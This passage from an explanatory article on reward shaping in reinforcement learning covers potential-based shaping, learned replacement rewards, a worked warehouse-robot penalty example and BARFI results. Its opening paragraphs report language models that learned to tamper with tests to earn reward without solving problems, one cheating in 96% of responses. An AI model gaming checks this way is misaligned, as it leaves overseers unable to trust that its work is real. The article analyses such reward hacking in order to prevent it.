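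Of eight models trained this way, two learned to get a pass without solving the problem. The researchers then took models that had not learned to cheat and gave them about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model before putting them through the same training. About 1.2% of the examples cheated. One model with 7 billion parameters went on to cheat in 96% of its final test responses, while another of similar size hardly ever did. In models that learned to cheat, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers stalled or fell.

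A correct answer and a tampered test both earn the full reward for passing, so a policy that always tampers is as good under this reward as one that always solves the problem. Adding a potential built from a process reward model's scores might lead the model to honest solutions sooner, but it wouldn't reduce the total reward for tampering, because preserving the optimal policies includes preserving ties between them. To break the tie, the designer has to change the task reward, here by checking the expression against a copy of the problem that the model can't edit.

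Most tasks don't have such an exact check. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, note that verifiable rewards usually cover only the final answer, so a sound derivation and a correct guess with invented reasoning earn the same reward. An inaccurate simulator can also cause problems, even when the task reward is perfect. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that two different models of an environment will almost always rank some pair of policies in opposite orders if the set of policies is large. Shaping preserves the ranking in the simulator and the ranking in reality, so it can't remove a disagreement between them.

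The constraint still helps a designer find the fault. If every added term is potential-based and correctly implemented, but the optimal policy behaves badly, the cause must be the task reward or the environment. A success check is often a few lines long and stays the same throughout a reward search, so it is easier to review than a generated sum of six terms that the language model may rewrite every round.

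### Replacement rewards

When a generated reward replaces the task reward, as in Eureka and Text2Reward, training has no task reward whose optimum a designer could preserve. Bahrpeyma contrasts shaping terms with reward models learned from human preferences. A reviewer can check a shaping term's formula to see whether it is safe, but no algebraic check can establish the safety of a learned replacement, which depends on whether it stays accurate as the agent's behavior moves away from the examples people judged.

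Skalse and colleagues say that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so "cannot be safely optimized". That conclusion is stronger than their theorem supports, since they also say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Their practical advice is more modest and seems right. They suggest using the learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it.

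If a task has a success check, the designer can often avoid the problem by training on the check and using the generated function as a potential, provided the function depends only on the state. But this works only if the check covers everything that matters. A simulated backflip that a person judges from video has no such check, so the designer would first have to write one or collect enough human judgments to build one.

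### Terms that are meant to change behavior

Policy invariance cancels both hints about how to do the task and penalties meant to change the agent's behavior, like the one for knocking over a mug.

Suppose a warehouse robot can reach a loading bay in two steps through an area where people work, or in three steps around it. The reward for arriving is 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so the discounted return is 0.90 for the short route and 0.81 for the long one. The designer wants a penalty of 0.5 for entering the work area.

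To turn the penalty into a potential, the designer gives the work area a potential of −0.5/0.9 = −0.556 and every other state a potential of zero. Entering the work area then changes the reward by 0.9 × (−0.556) = −0.5, as intended. But if the robot leaves one step later, it earns 0.556, which is worth 0.5 after discounting and cancels the whole penalty.

| Reward | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
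| Task reward only | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| With a direct penalty of 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| With the penalty as a potential | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Penalty in the task reward, distance as a potential | 0.60 | 1.01 |

A larger penalty wouldn't help, because the refund would grow with it. The potential might keep the robot out of the work area early in training, while its value estimates are still poor. A designer who tested the robot then could conclude that the penalty worked, but further training would teach the robot to take the short route.

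When the penalty is part of the shaping, the theorem keeps it from changing the optimal route. The remedy is to put the penalty in the task reward and apply the theorem only to the rest. In the last row, the potential is minus 0.1 for each step remaining on the shortest route to the bay. This shaping adds 0.2 to the return of both routes, so the long route's return is still 0.41 higher. The theorem now ensures that even bad hints can't change which route is optimal under the task reward, which includes the penalty.

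A designer can tell a hint from a requirement by asking whether they would still want the term if the agent already knew how to do the task perfectly. They would no longer need a reward for approaching the bay, but they would still want a penalty for endangering people. A language model could return the two kinds of term as separate functions so that a person can review the requirements. Mistakes in the requirements would have their full effect on the optimal policy, because only the hints are prevented from changing it. A penalty can also be too small, and in this example any penalty below 0.09 would leave the short route optimal.

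### Training that stops short of the optimum

An agent may never reach the optimal policy, even though potential-based shaping preserves it. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) reports several settings in which agents trained with this shaping performed very badly. The paper compares it with adding the same hints directly and with its own method, BARFI, which learns how much weight to give each hint. The maximum score on CartPole is 500, and a score near 1 on Mountain Car means the car reliably reaches the goal.

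| Task and hint | Added directly | Potential-based | BARFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, copy a good controller | 498.9 | 9.0 | 487.2 |
| CartPole, do the opposite | 9.0 | 500.0 | 475.5 |
| Mountain Car, push in the direction of motion | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Mountain Car, go fast | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

In the CartPole results, good advice ruined the agent's performance and bad advice produced a perfect score because converting the advice into shaping rewards reversed it. The good advice gives 5 for copying the controller's action and −1 for any other action. Gupta and colleagues used this number as the potential of each state-action pair. From any step onward, the shaping rewards then add up to minus the number for the current action, apart from a term at the end of the episode. Copying the controller therefore lowers the total by 5, and any other action raises it by 1.

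Gupta and colleagues blame this failure on potentials that depend on actions, which the original theorem doesn't cover. But dependence on actions can't explain the last row, because the car's speed is part of the state. In the standard version of Mountain Car, speed never exceeds 0.07, so even a mistake with the terminal potential could hardly outweigh a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The optimal policy almost certainly still reached the goal, even though the trained agents didn't.

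A second result in the same paper suggests why. REINFORCE, one of the two standard algorithms in the comparison, changes the probability of each action according to the rewards that follow it. With a correct potential, the shaping rewards from any step onward add up to −Φ(s), whichever action the agent takes in state s. Because this sum doesn't depend on the action, the average update is the same as with the task reward alone. Until the car first reaches the goal, that average is zero, and the potential adds only noise.

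The amount of noise depends on the potential. Suppose an agent chooses once between action A, which earns a reward of 1, and action B, which earns 0. It currently picks each with probability 0.5. REINFORCE changes the policy's single parameter by 0.5 times the reward after A and by −0.5 times the reward after B. A positive change makes A more likely.

| Potential of the starting state | Change after A | Change after B | Average | Variance |
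|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 3 | −1.00 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 1.56 |

A potential equal to the agent's current average reward removes all the noise. A potential of 3 multiplies the variance by 25, so the agent needs 25 times as many attempts for an equally precise update. Each time the agent tries the better action, it also becomes less likely to try that action again. Gupta and colleagues note that this can happen when a designer uses the optimal value function, which many designers try to approximate, as the potential for an agent that is still bad at the task.

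It is less clear that shaping made the Mountain Car agents worse, because the comparison doesn't include agents trained on the task reward alone, which might also have scored zero. The problem also depends on the algorithm. A learner that estimates the value of each state can use a potential as a first guess, and Müller and Kudenko's robot arms learned faster with one. More data reduces the noise from a bad potential, but a designer with a fixed training budget may reasonably prefer a directly added hint that works, as it did in two of the four rows.

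BARFI is designed to get the benefit of direct hints without their risks. It trains a policy on a weighted mix of the task reward and the hint, then adjusts the weights to increase the policy's measured task return. In a grid world with a task reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a bonus of 50 for each visit to the center, agents that received the bonus directly learned to loop around the center, while BARFI learned to cancel the bonus. Because BARFI selects weights by measured performance, it doesn't guarantee policy invariance, and it needs agents that earn some task reward.

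BARFI can also cancel a penalty the designer wants. In a running task, Gupta and colleagues treated forward movement as the task reward and a penalty for torque, the turning force at the robot's joints, as the hint. When they made the penalty four times as large, the standard methods stopped learning while BARFI continued to improve. BARFI's outer objective counts only forward movement, so BARFI can increase that objective by giving the penalty less weight. If the designer wants to save energy, the torque penalty has to be part of the task reward.
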